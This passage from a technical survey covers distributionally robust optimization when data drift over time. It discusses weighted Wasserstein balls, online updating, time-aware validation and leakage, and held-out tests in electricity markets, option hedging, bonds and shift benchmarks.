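Keehan and colleagues also find the best settings for two older schemes. A window gives equal weight to the most recent observations and discards the rest. Exponential smoothing reduces the weight by a fixed percentage for each further period back. For δ = 10ρ, the best window has 6 observations, and the best smoothing rate is 3/11, or about 0.27, so each observation has 73% of the weight of the next newer one. The last column below gives N_eff(δ − D)², in units of ρ²:

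| Weighting | Weight on the latest observation | Effective sample size | Average age | Value to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.20 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 285 |
| Smoothing at 0.27 | 0.27 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 254 |
| Window of 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 3.5 | 253.5 |
| Latest observation only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Equal weights on 100 periods | 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 | 0 |

If the best weights bound the chance of missing next period's distribution at 1%, the best window or smoothing rate bounds it at just under 1.7%, and the latest observation alone bounds it at 27%. Equal weights on 100 periods give no guarantee, because the possible drift is five times the radius.

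The best weights depend on δ and ρ only through their ratio, δ/ρ. Doubling this ratio from 10 to 20 lengthens the best window from 6 observations to 13, because a larger ball allows older data. The weights also depend on the order. At order 2, they fall with the square of the age, and for δ = 10ρ only the last four observations have nonzero weights, of about 0.35, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.12.

The limit kρ allows for drift that always goes in the same direction. If the distribution moves at random, its typical distance after k periods grows like √k. At order 1 and with δ = 10ρ, replacing kρ with ρ√k makes the best weights cover the last 99 periods instead of the last 9. A random walk stays within such limits only with high probability, so the guarantee does not apply directly, but Keehan and colleagues still consider the resulting weights a useful guide.

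### Why the radius cannot shrink to zero

Even the latest observation is one period old, so D is at least ρ for any choice of weights. If the distribution drifts as fast as the limit allows, a ball with a radius below ρ will generally not contain next period's distribution, however much data the modeller has.

In practice the radius has to be larger than ρ, because only a few observations are recent enough to be useful. Suppose each observation is a single number and the modeller uses data from the last s periods. The sampling error is then roughly proportional to 1/√s, and the drift to sρ. Their total is smallest when s is proportional to ρ^(−2/3), which makes the radius proportional to the cube root of ρ. If the drift is eight times slower, the modeller can use four times as much history, but the radius only halves.

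Keehan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for slow drift. When drift is fast, their bound uses only the latest observation, and the radius grows in proportion to ρ. When each observation contains more numbers, the radius shrinks even more slowly as drift decreases, because of the curse of dimensionality.

### One ball for each observation

Another option is to draw a separate ball around each observation, with a larger radius for older ones, and restrict the adversary to distributions that lie in every ball. Selvi and colleagues used the intersection of two balls, one around the training data and one around auxiliary data.

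Intersecting the balls works badly when each is centered on a single observation, even if there is no drift. Suppose weekly demand is either 40 or 60, with equal probability. The order-1 distance from any single observation to this distribution is 10, because half of the probability has to move by 20. Each ball therefore needs a radius of at least 10 to contain the true distribution, however long the history. At that radius, the intersection of the balls around 40 and 60 contains every distribution between 40 and 60 with an average of 50, including one in which demand is always 50. More observations don't shrink the intersection, because they are also 40 or 60. By contrast, one ball around 1,000 equally weighted observations needs a radius of only 0.62 to contain the true distribution 95% of the time.

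Keehan and colleagues show that the problem gets worse with more dimensions. Their example uses the order-2 Wasserstein distance and data spread evenly through a sphere of radius 1. Any ball of distributions that is centred on one observation and contains the true distribution also contains the distribution with all its probability at the sphere's centre. In ten dimensions, that distribution is 0.91 away from the true one, which is nearly the sphere's radius.

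In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) favour intersecting balls to combine several imperfect sources, such as a small hospital's few records and a large medical centre's data. They prove that this is less conservative than using one ball around a mixture of the sources. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns a mixture ball large enough to contain the whole intersection. A weighted ball can be much smaller because sampling errors from different periods partly cancel out, which is why a radius of 0.62 is enough in the demand example instead of 10.

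Intersections also require a lot of computation. The size of the exact problem grows with the product of the sources' sample sizes, which is 100 million for four sources with 100 observations each. Şen and colleagues therefore use an approximation that gives an upper bound on the robust loss. In their experiments, this bound stayed close to the exact value wherever they could calculate both.

### A simulated inventory test

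Keehan and colleagues tested the weighted ball on a newsvendor who loses 4 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold unit. Each of 1,000 customers buys one unit with a probability that starts at 0.1 in normal periods and 0.5 in periods of shortage, which occur a tenth of the time. Both probabilities then change by a random step each period, and the largest possible step sets the amount of drift. Without drift, the best order would be about 112 units.

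They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 periods each, using balls of order 2. In each simulation, they tried many combinations of δ and ρ, placing orders for periods 71 to 100 with only the data available before each order. They kept the combination with the lowest total cost and used it to order for period 101. They tuned smoothing and the intersection of balls in the same way.

When drift was small, ordinary training with equal weights had the lowest cost. The weighted method matches ordinary training when δ and ρ are both zero, but tuning on 30 periods did not always select those values. With moderate or large drift, the weighted method had the lowest cost and ordinary training did poorly. The weighted method did better than the intersection of balls at every level of drift.

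The advantage was larger with several products. With ten products, the weighted method's cost was about 11% below smoothing's when the probabilities could change by up to 0.05 per period, and about 15% below when they could change by up to 0.1. Even the lower limit allows fast drift, since in the test with one product, steps of up to 0.05 typically change expected demand by about 20 units per period, twice the random variation around its starting level. Adding products also increases the total drift, which accounts for part of the larger advantage.

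Linearly decreasing weights did about as well as the best weights for order 2, so a modeller does not need the exact formula. Keehan and colleagues attribute the gain over smoothing to robustness. But smoothing uses different weights from their method and also lacks its ball of nearby distributions, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Updating the model as data arrive

Solving the whole problem again after every observation becomes slow as data accumulate. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, update the existing model instead. Each time a data point arrives, their algorithm takes three steps:

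1. Add the point to the empirical distribution, and centre a ball of the same radius on the result.
2. Find the worst-case distribution in that ball for the current model.
3. Move the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the expected loss under that distribution. After t data points, the size of this move is proportional to 1/√t.

The final model is the average of the models from all the rounds. Chen and colleagues compare its robust loss, over a ball around the true distribution, with the lowest robust loss any model could achieve. For T data points with m numbers each and a distance of order p, the difference shrinks with high probability like T^(−min(p/m, 1/2)), up to a logarithmic factor. When p = 1 and m > 2, this is the same slow rate at which a ball that must contain the true distribution can shrink. The proof requires light-tailed data and a loss that is convex in the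 parameters and is the maximum of several concave functions of the data.

The ball's radius can stay fixed, whereas an earlier online method needed it to shrink to zero. At order 1, moving the ball's centre by a distance w changes the robust loss by at most Lw, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. This bound holds for any radius, so the robust loss around the data approaches the robust loss around the true distribution as the data's distribution approaches the true one.

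Step 2 takes the most computing. For order 1, Chen and colleagues speed it up by dividing the adversary's budget among the data points. They search for the transport penalty at which the points together use the entire budget. They report substantial speedups over Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. Their analysis assumes that the loss grows more slowly than linearly with distance, which excludes absolute error on unbounded data.

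In *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression*, Wang and Stellato (2025) sort the incoming data into a fixed number of clusters. They centre the ball on the cluster averages, weighted by the number of points in each cluster, so the problem stops growing. In their portfolio and classification experiments, this cut total computing time more than tenfold, even compared with ordinary training, with little loss in solution quality.

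Both guarantees assume that every data point comes independently from the same distribution, and both methods count old points as much as new ones. The methods handle the computation when data arrive over time, but they don't correct for drift. In the shop example, the centre would still be 50.5 units behind after 100 weeks, so the calculated robust loss could be wrong by as much as 50.5L. A modeller could run the three steps above with a weighted centre instead, but the convergence proof would no longer apply because there would be no fixed distribution to converge to.

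### Assumptions that real series may break

Keehan and colleagues let the distribution change but assume that the observations are independent once the distributions are given. In many real series, one unusually busy day tends to follow another. If half of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next day, a long series of N days contains about as much information about the average as N/3 independent days. An effective sample size calculated by assuming independence therefore overstates how much information the data contain. Extending the guarantee to dependent data is an open problem.

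A small drift limit ρ rules out sudden breaks. If a competitor's closure raises a shop's demand by 50 units overnight, the limit holds only if ρ is at least 50. Setting ρ that high allows for such a jump every week and leaves the shop with almost no usable history. A modeller who knows the date of a past break can instead set a higher limit, and so a lower weight, just for data from before it, because the formula for the best weights works with any list of drift limits. Similarly, a shop ordering for December can set a lower limit for last December than for last June. But if the break comes after the latest observation, no choice of weights helps, and the radius has to cover the jump.

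The guarantee requires a known limit, ρ, on how far the distribution can move from one period to the next. With one observation per period, the modeller cannot measure that distance. In the inventory test, ρ was tuned to suit past drift, so it may not hold for the next step.

The guarantee covers only the next period. If a model is used for 12 periods without refitting, the distribution in the last period can be up to 11ρ further away, so the radius has to grow by 11ρ to maintain the guarantee.

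## How to test a robust model on a held-out period

Modellers test how well a robust model predicts later data by using a held-out period, which comes after the training data. The result is informative only if nothing from that period influenced the model.

### Why a random split flatters the model

In a random split, most test days have training days just before and after them. If neighbouring days are alike, a model can score well by copying outcomes from the days around each test day, which is impossible for days in the future. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, measured the effect on an icebreaker's fuel records, taken every second. Their main measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On a random split, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.99,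 and ridge regression, a linear model with a squared penalty, scored 0.80. When they trained on the first 80% of the records and tested on the rest, the random forest fell to −0.36 and ridge regression rose to 0.84, so the random split had ranked the two models in the wrong order for predicting later records.

How close the training days are to the test days matters more than how many there are. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) ran five-fold cross-validation on pure noise. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 when the data were shuffled, but 0.004 when each fold was an unbroken stretch of time. Both schemes trained on the same amount of data from after the test days.

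A random split also hides the drift that the radius δ is supposed to cover, so a δ chosen on a random split accounts only for sampling error. Suppose again that a shop's average demand rises by one unit a week, and that the shop has 100 weeks of data. In a random split, the training and test weeks have about the same average demand. If the shop trains on the first 80 weeks and tests on the last 20, the averages differ by 50 units.

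No fixed correction can turn a random-split score into a reliable estimate of performance in a later period. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied predictions of clicks on online adverts. For logistic regression, the gap between predicted and actual click rates was a little over half as large on a random split as on the day after training. The random split also made the model look better at ranking adverts, but that advantage disappeared when Liu moved the training window one day later.

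### A schedule for 1,000 days

With 1,000 daily observations, a modeller can proceed as follows:

1. Fit the model on days 1 to 700, once for each candidate radius, including zero.
2. Score each version on days 701 to 850, and keep the radius with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the model on days 1 to 850 with that radius.
4. Predict days 851 to 1,000, and calculate the test loss once.

After another 150 days, the modeller rolls the schedule forward, choosing δ on days 851 to 1,000 (the old test period, which now comes before the new one) and testing on days 1,001 to 1,150. The modeller can start the training data from day 1 each time or drop the oldest 150 days, which suits faster drift.

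Starting earlier gives several test periods without waiting for new data:

| Fit each candidate on days | Choose δ on days | Refit on days | Test on days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 251–400 | 1–400 | 401–550 |
| 1–400 | 401–550 | 1–550 | 551–700 |
| 1–550 | 551–700 | 1–700 | 701–850 |
| 1–700 | 701–850 | 1–850 | 851–1,000 |

The four test losses together measure the whole procedure, including how it chooses δ. Li proves that if all training data must come before the test data, the share of the data in the smallest training set plus the share used for testing cannot exceed 1 (here, 0.4 and 0.6). Testing on more of the past therefore means training the earliest models on less data than the final model will have.

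When outcomes take time to appear, the modeller has to leave a gap between the data used to fit the model and the data used to choose δ. If the model predicts a return over the next 20 days, the outcome for day 700 is unknown until day 720. To choose δ on data from day 701 onwards, the modeller has to stop fitting at about day 680.

Time order can matter as much for tuning as for testing. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, in several ways and tested each version on the same later period. R² was 0.69 when each validation block came after its training data, and about zero when the training data also included data from after the block. This result covers only one model on one ship. On a benchmark of tabular data, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that random splits gave about the same accuracy as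 a new time-based split, but less stable results.

### How information leaks from the test period

Scaling constants are a common source of leakage, and in robust training they affect the ground cost as well as the inputs. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 over the first 850 days and 3 over the last 150, with the same mean. Its standard deviation over all 1,000 days is 1.48. If the modeller divides by 1.48 instead of 1, a radius of 0.5 covers moves of up to 0.74 in the original units. This widens the neighbourhood by 48% just before the feature becomes more variable, an adjustment nobody could have known to make on day 850. Calculating the constants from the training days alone adds almost no computing time, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning*.

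Choosing features can also leak information from the held-out data. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 60 random labels and 10,000 random features. If the modeller picks the features that best match all 60 labels and only then cross-validates, the model appears to get 56 labels right, although no feature has a real connection to the labels. To avoid this leak, the modeller has to repeat the selection within each training period.

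Many forecasting models take the last few days as inputs. If the modeller builds these input windows before splitting the data, some training examples contain days from the test period. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) found that this overlap lowered the measured error of temperature forecasts by up to 20.5% in ten-fold cross-validation, but usually by less than 5% with a single split by date.

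A feature may also be unavailable when the forecast is made. Chittamuru and colleagues left out engine speed because a planner does not know it before the voyage.

### The cost of choosing δ on the test period

If the modeller tries several radii on the test period and reports the best result, information from that period leaks into the choice of radius. Suppose 30 radii all have an expected loss of 20, and daily losses have a standard deviation of 10. Over 150 independent days, the average loss has a standard error of 0.82. If the radii's errors are independent of each other, the lowest measured loss will on average be 2.04 standard errors below the true value, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The best radius then has a measured loss of about 18.3, an apparent improvement of 8% that will not recur on new data.

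For other numbers of independent settings, K, *VST* (2026), a study of investment portfolios, quotes the approximation

0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eK)),

where Φ⁻¹(u) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability u. This gives 2.07 standard errors for 30 settings and 2.53 for 100.

Choosing δ on the test period is unsafe even though similar radii usually have correlated errors. Correlation does reduce the exaggeration. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the best of 30 radii looks only 0.65 standard errors too good. But correlation also makes the comparison with an ordinary model more precise. If that model's errors have the same correlation with the others, the winner's false advantage is 1.44 standard errors of the difference in loss, the same as with independent errors.

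Repeating the test does not remove this bias. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of FinMem, a trading program whose developers reported five repeated trials but had chosen its risk setting by its return in the test period. Statistical corrections such as White's Reality Check compare the best setting's result with the best result that chance would produce. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, objects that these corrections require the number of settings tried, which researchers often do not know.

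Choosing the radius on the test period may inflate the result only slightly if few radii are tried. In *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants*, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) tried four radii on each of two 30-day test periods. The best radius was 0.25 in spring and 0.5 in autumn. In autumn, the best radius raised revenue by 0.76% over the same controller without robustness. Using the spring radius in autumn would have raised it by 0.69%, which is the fairer estimate because that radius was chosen without the autumn data.

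### Comparisons that isolate robustness

A robust model may beat its rivals because it has better features or fresher data. To rule this out, the modeller needs to compare it with the same model at δ = 0, using the same features, data weights and retraining dates. The inventory test by Keehan and colleagues lacked this comparison. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) compare their method with both a radius of zero and a design for the worst case of all, so they can tell whether an intermediate radius beats both extremes.

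Even if the robust model improves on δ = 0, an ordinary penalty might do as well. The modeller should therefore tune one on the same validation days, trying as many values as for δ. Where the two methods are equivalent, any difference in their results suggests unequal tuning or a mistake.

When the data drift, the test also needs to compare the robust model with an ordinary model retrained on recent data. If the ordinary model does as well, frequent retraining may be enough. The amount of recent data needs tuning too. When Liu corrected click predictions using the previous 6 hours of data, the gap between predicted and actual click rates grew in about a third of cases. The gap grew much less often with 12 hours of data, and more often again with 24.

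A simple formula is also worth including in the comparison. On the icebreaker, a three-coefficient formula based on speed and draught beat every tuned tree-based model that used the same speed measurement.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose an ordinary model and a robust model have these losses over a test period of ten months:

| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine calm months | 8 | 10 |
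| One crisis month | 28 | 16 |
| Average | 10 | 10.6 |
| CVaR (worst tenth of months) | 28 | 16 |
| Standard deviation across months | 6 | 1.8 |

A business that can absorb a bad month should prefer the ordinary model for its lower average loss, while a fund that would fail if it lost more than 20 in a month should prefer the robust one. CVaR suits someone who cares about the worst cases but doesn't know when they will occur. The spread across months helps with planning, but it isn't enough on its own because a model that lost 30 every month would have no spread.

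The modeller should choose the measure before seeing the results, and define bad periods by something other than the models' losses, such as whether the economy was in recession. If the bad months are those in which the ordinary model did worst, an equally good rival will tend to look better in them, because some of the ordinary model's losses were bad luck. The modeller can check a claim that the robust loss is an upper bound by counting how often the actual loss stayed below it.

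### Why one test period is weak evidence

Losses on nearby days tend to be similar, and this serial dependence reduces the evidence in a test period. If half of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next, as in the case considered earlier, 150 days provide about as much evidence as 50 independent ones. If nine tenths carries over, they provide about as much as 8. Tail measures use even less of the data, since the worst 5% of 150 days is only seven or eight days.

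A crisis can affect every day for weeks, so a test period with one crisis provides roughly one observation of how the models compare in a crisis. If two models are equally good, the robust one has a 1 in 2 chance of predicting better in any given crisis by luck. The probability that it predicts better in every crisis by luck falls below 5% only after five independent crises, which can take decades to occur.

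One partial remedy is to compare average losses over blocks of time instead of single observations. Chittamuru and colleagues divided their test period into 100 blocks, and ridge regression beat the random forest in 65 to 77 of them, depending on the features and tuning. Neighbouring blocks may still share the same weather or voyage.

### Tests of equal forecast accuracy

The standard test is the one Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let d_t be the ordinary model's loss minus the robust model's on day t, and d̄ the average over T test days. The test statistic is

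DM = √T · d̄ / ω̂,

where ω̂² estimates the long-run variance, which includes the covariances between different days. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

Suppose the robust model's loss is lower by 0.4 on average over 150 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 2. If the days were independent, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic would be 2.45. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the long-run variance is three times as large and DM is only 1.41, a value that could easily arise by chance.

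Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, identify two weaknesses. An advantage in one part of the test period can cancel out a disadvantage in another, and errors in the fitted parameters can make the test find differences too often. Their variant takes three steps:

1. Average d_t over every run of τ consecutive days, where τ is 0.3·T^0.65 rounded down. For 150 test days, τ is 7.
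2. Take the largest of these averages, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by √τ/ω̂.
3. Compare the result with a threshold that allows for the search over many windows.

Over such short windows, the effect of parameter errors is small compared with the daily noise. One simulation compared forecasts from penalised regressions that would have been equally accurate with ideal parameters. With 500 training points and 200 test points, the original test found a difference 14.3% of the time and the variant 6.4%, against a target of 5%. With 50 training points and 300 test points, the rates were 27.6% and 15.9%, so the variant needs a reasonably large training sample. Another version, for losses that become more volatile during a crisis, first divides each loss difference by a local estimate of its standard deviation.

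The variant is useful for finding brief advantages. Demetrescu and colleagues applied it to American economic forecasts and found that professional forecasters beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions. It is less suitable for judging protection against over-fitting, because over-fitting is a problem of imperfect parameters and the variant compares models as if their parameters were ideal. The original test can be used instead, since it can be applied to the forecasts themselves, including the effects of fitting.

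Neither test detects short-lived advantages reliably. In simulations with 200 test points, where one model was better only in the last tenth of the period, the variant detected a difference about 12% of the time and the original test about 8%. Both tests could therefore easily miss the advantage of a robust model that helps only in a brief crisis.

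## What tests on held-out periods have found

Few studies fit a robust model on one period and test it on a later one. Most of those that use a Wasserstein neighbourhood come from electricity markets and finance, where prices change quickly and one bad day can be very expensive. Several of them test decisions, such as bids or trades, rather than forecasts. Larger benchmarks of real changes in data mostly compare places or groups of people rather than time periods, and they mostly test methods whose neighbourhoods are formed by reweighting the data.

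### Forecasting electricity prices through a spike

Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices in PJM, a wholesale electricity market in the eastern United States. Their forecasts are linear in 48 inputs, which are PJM's 24 hourly demand forecasts and their squares. They trained on the 61 days of May and June 2013 and tested on the 31 days of July, which they chose because its price spikes exceeded any in the training data. They scaled all the data with constants from the training months alone.

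Both models compared let prices and demand forecasts change within an order-2 Wasserstein ball. One minimises the worst-case mean squared error, and the other the worst-case CVaR of the squared error over the worst 1% of days.

The July CVaR of both models at first fell as the radius δ rose from almost zero, so some robustness was better than none. The model trained on CVaR had a lower July CVaR than the model trained on average error at every radius from 0.00001 to 100,000. Its forecasts were more accurate on days with large spikes and slightly less accurate on ordinary days. This loss of accuracy on ordinary days comes from training on CVaR instead of the average error. Both models are robust, so comparing them doesn't show how robustness itself affects accuracy.

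The tail results depend on very little data. One per cent of July's 31 days is less than one day, so the July CVaR is the squared error on the worst day of the month. The same is true in training, which covers 61 days. The published forecasts, for 13 to 22 July, use the radii that gave the lowest CVaR in July (0.026 for the CVaR model and 0.015 for the other). Al Taha and Bitar did this for illustration and suggest cross-validation for real use. The forecasts therefore show what the method could achieve with a well-chosen radius, but not whether a forecaster could have chosen that radius at the end of June.

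The best radius was also too small for the neighbourhood to contain a month with large spikes. After scaling, every training price lies between 0 and 1. If one price on one day in 31 exceeds the training maximum by e, the order-2 distance from the training data is at least e/√31. With a radius of 0.026, e can be at most 0.145, about 15% of the training price range.

The improvement may therefore come from ordinary regularisation. Each hour's forecast has 49 coefficients fitted to only 61 days of data, so almost any restraint on the slopes should help. For a single outcome and squared error, robust training at order 2 is the same as adding a penalty on the slopes. Al Taha and Bitar did not compare their models with a penalised regression, which would have shown whether robust training improves forecasts more than such a penalty does.

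### Selling wind power and running batteries

A Finnish wind producer must commit by noon to an amount of energy for each hour of the next day. Suppose a producer promises 100 MWh at the market price of €40 per MWh and delivers only 90. The sale brings in €4,000, but the producer has to buy the missing 10 MWh at the balancing price. This costs €500 if the balancing price is €50 per MWh and €30,000 if it is €3,000. The balancing price exceeded €3,000 in five of the hours between January 2017 and January 2021.

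Aolaritei, Bangoura and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging against Black Swans in Day-Ahead Energy Markets*, tested robust bids on those four years of data. For each hour, they selected the one-third of training hours with the most similar production forecasts and gave the closest ones the most weight. They drew an order-1 ball around the prices and production in those hours. The baseline bid was the average of 52 production forecasts from the energy company Fortum.

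The radius was set from the frequency of past price spikes. At order 1, moving a share w of the probability by a distance q uses up wq of the radius. The balancing price was above €200 in 0.68% of hours, which implies a radius of about 1.3. Thresholds of €500, €1,000 and €3,000 imply radii between 0.2 and 0.4. The tests used radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, holding out each of 17 seasons in turn and training on the other 16. The table shows the change in profit compared with the baseline.

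| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | +21.0% | +22.1% | +22.6% |
| Average of the other 16 seasons | −0.2% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Worst of the other seasons | −1.7% | −2.1% | −2.5% |
| Other seasons with a gain | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Spring 2020 had two extreme price spikes, and in the second the baseline lost more than €2 million within a few hours. The season also had many smaller spikes of €200 to €300, so robust bids earned more even outside the two extreme ones. Other seasons also had extreme spikes, but robust bids brought no large gain in any of them. Aolaritei and colleagues explain that the method guards against the usual frequency and size of spikes but does not guarantee protection against each one.

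The cost in ordinary seasons is like an insurance premium. If the baseline earned the same profit every season, the gain in spring 2020 would cover the cost of about 36 average seasons, or nine years, at the largest radius and about 114 seasons at the smallest. These figures are too favourable because the crashes had reduced the baseline's profit in spring 2020, which made the same gain in euros a larger percentage of it. Four years of data with one such season are also not enough to estimate how often they occur.

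The test also used information that a producer would not have had. The training data for spring 2020 include the seasons after it, and Aolaritei and colleagues calculated the spike frequencies from all four years, including the test season. The three radii gave similar results in spring 2020, so the choice among them mattered little there. But someone with only data from before 2020 might have chosen a radius outside this range.

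The baseline also does not use prices, which is a bigger problem. Even without robustness, a producer who knows that shortfalls are expensive should bid below the average forecast. Suppose the market price is €40, the average balancing price is €50 for a shortfall and €35 for a surplus, and these prices do not depend on production. As in the newsvendor's problem, the bid with the highest expected profit is then the amount that production falls below with probability (40 − 35)/(50 − 35), or one third. A robust bid with a radius of zero would include this adjustment, but the published comparison leaves that bid out. Some of the 21% gain may therefore come from using past prices, and the test cannot show how much.

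In the two 30-day tests mentioned earlier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn compared their robust controller with a closer baseline, the same controller without the robust term. The controller decides when 25 simulated buildings in Oslo, with shared batteries, solar panels and wind turbines, should buy or sell electricity. Because the cost is linear in the uncertain price, robustness at order 1 adds a penalty of δ times the amount of energy traded, with different weights on buying and selling.

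With the best radius for each period, revenue rose from €1,046 to €1,055 in spring 2024 and from €669 to €674 in autumn. A controller with perfect knowledge of future prices and weather would have earned €1,502 and €927, so robustness closed about 2% of the gap in each period. With a radius of 2, the largest tested, revenue fell by 3.0% in spring and 7.8% in autumn, several times the gain from the best radius. Neither period had a crisis like the one in Finland, so the results provide little evidence about protection against extreme prices.

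### Hedging options before and during March 2020

A bank that sells an option owes the buyer a payment that depends on a share price, and it trades the share to offset this risk. In deep hedging, a neural network decides the trades. He et al. trained such networks against a Wasserstein adversary, using their version of the shared-budget attack, and compared them with networks trained in the ordinary way.

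The first test used simulated prices with randomly changing volatility and measured each strategy's loss by its CVaR, which reflects the worst outcomes. With only 5,000 price paths for training, ordinary networks had an average loss of 6.21 on a million new paths, while networks trained against changes in both price and volatility had an average loss of 2.86. The robust networks' results also depended less on which 5,000 paths they were trained on, and the worst of them lost 3.60, compared with 10.62 for the worst ordinary network. As the training set grew towards 100,000 paths, both kinds of network approached a loss of about 1.95 and the advantage of robust training almost disappeared.

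We would expect this pattern from a method that reduces over-fitting. When He and colleagues changed the simulation's parameters by up to 10% for the test, they saw almost the same pattern. In that test, the method therefore seems to help mainly because there are few training paths, and robustness to the changed parameters seems to add little.

Their test on real prices is different, because each network trained on 100,000 simulated paths and the source of the data changed sharply. They held out share prices from 9 March 2020, when the COVID-19 crash was under way. One set of training paths used fixed parameters estimated from the 250 days before the test. The other drew parameters at random from the range of 26 estimates for periods between September 2008 and March 2020. In both cases the networks minimised entropic risk instead of CVaR. Entropic risk also gives large losses extra weight,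 but it counts every outcome. The table gives the profit or loss on each share, with every share price scaled to start at 10.

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed parameters | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 | −2.19 |
| Robust, fixed parameters | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary, varied parameters | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
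| Robust, varied parameters | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.37 |

With fixed parameters, robust training improved the result for all five shares, by 1.78 on average. The year before the crash was a poor guide to the weeks that followed, and training against an adversary made the networks depend less on it. A shortage of training paths cannot explain the improvement, since the networks had 100,000 of them.

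Varying the simulation parameters gave almost the same average improvement, 1.76, without any adversary, probably because the earlier estimates go back to the 2008 financial crisis and so include much more volatile markets. Adding robust training to the varied parameters helped for only three of the five shares. It made the result worse by about 0.01 each for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway, and improved the average by only 0.06. A bank with a long and varied price history would get most of the protection by using that history in the simulation. Robust training seems more useful to a bank that has only recent data or does not know which parameters might change.

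Five shares also provide much less evidence than five independent tests, because all five price paths go through the same crash. Each share's result comes from a single path, a weakness that He and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that performance is sensitive to the radius, whose best value may differ between models.

### Positions in US Treasury bonds

Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals*, tested robust positions in US Treasury bonds over a longer period. Their neighbourhood contains every distribution of the forecast errors that satisfies limits on the mean and on the variances and covariances. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye introduced this kind of set in 2010. It is closer to Scarf's set of demand distributions than to a Wasserstein ball around the data.

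The data are month-end yields for 15 maturities, from three months to 30 years, between January 2006 and August 2025. Liu and Cheng forecast the next month's yields with a random forest and with a linear model, and refitted both every month on the previous 60 months. A robust investor and a non-robust investor then used the same forecasts to choose a position for each of the 80 months from January 2019, so robustness affected only the positions. The robust investor calculated the radii from past data alone.

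They scored the positions by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit divided by its standard deviation:

| Position | Random forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Robust to errors in the mean | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Robust to errors in the mean and the covariances | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Robustness lowered the Sharpe ratio for the better forecasts and made almost no difference for the worse ones. Liu and Cheng consider this unsurprising, because the method gives up some return for protection that does not raise the ratio. That is a fair defence if the investor cares about rare large losses, but comparing Sharpe ratios gives no evidence that robustness reduced those losses.

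The rule for the radius explains part of the cost. It aims for 95% confidence that the set contains the true average error, and the robust investor stays out of the market when the promised monthly return, in standard deviations, is below

4.45 R/√M.

M is the number of past months, and R is the size of an unusually large past error after scaling. If the errors at the 15 maturities were normally distributed, R could be as high as 5. After 100 months, the investor would then invest only if the forecast return for a single month exceeded 2.2 standard deviations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that choosing a Wasserstein radius to contain the true distribution was similarly overcautious. Liu and Cheng did not try smaller radii, so a less cautious investor might have lost less.

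Eighty months are also too few to estimate Sharpe ratios precisely. If the ratios are annual, as their size suggests, each has a standard error of about 0.4, twice the fall from 1.15 to 0.95. The robust and ordinary positions are often similar, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios is probably less uncertain, but Liu and Cheng do not report a test of it.

### Benchmarks of real changes in data

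Studies of a single market can be unrepresentative, because researchers choose the data, the period and the radius. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many methods on many data sets. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called WhyShift, which uses American census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips to compare 22 methods across more than 86,000 combinations of settings. Most of the tests train a model in one place, such as California, and apply it in another, such as Puerto Rico.

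The robust methods did not clearly outperform the others. Their accuracy varied a lot with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one pair of places to the next. Ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost were competitive without any robust training, although they also lost much of their accuracy in the new place. In a revised version from August 2025, which covers 45 methods and 172 pairs of distributions, robust methods perform no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how researchers tuned it mattered more than the choice of neighbourhood or its radius.

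One reason may be the kind of change in such data. The features can change, as when a population gets older, or the relationship between features and outcomes can change, as when the same job pays less in another place. To separate the two, WhyShift compared a model's errors in both places on the kinds of people common to both. Since these people have similar features, any difference in error must come from a change in the relationship. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, this kind of change caused more than half of the fall.

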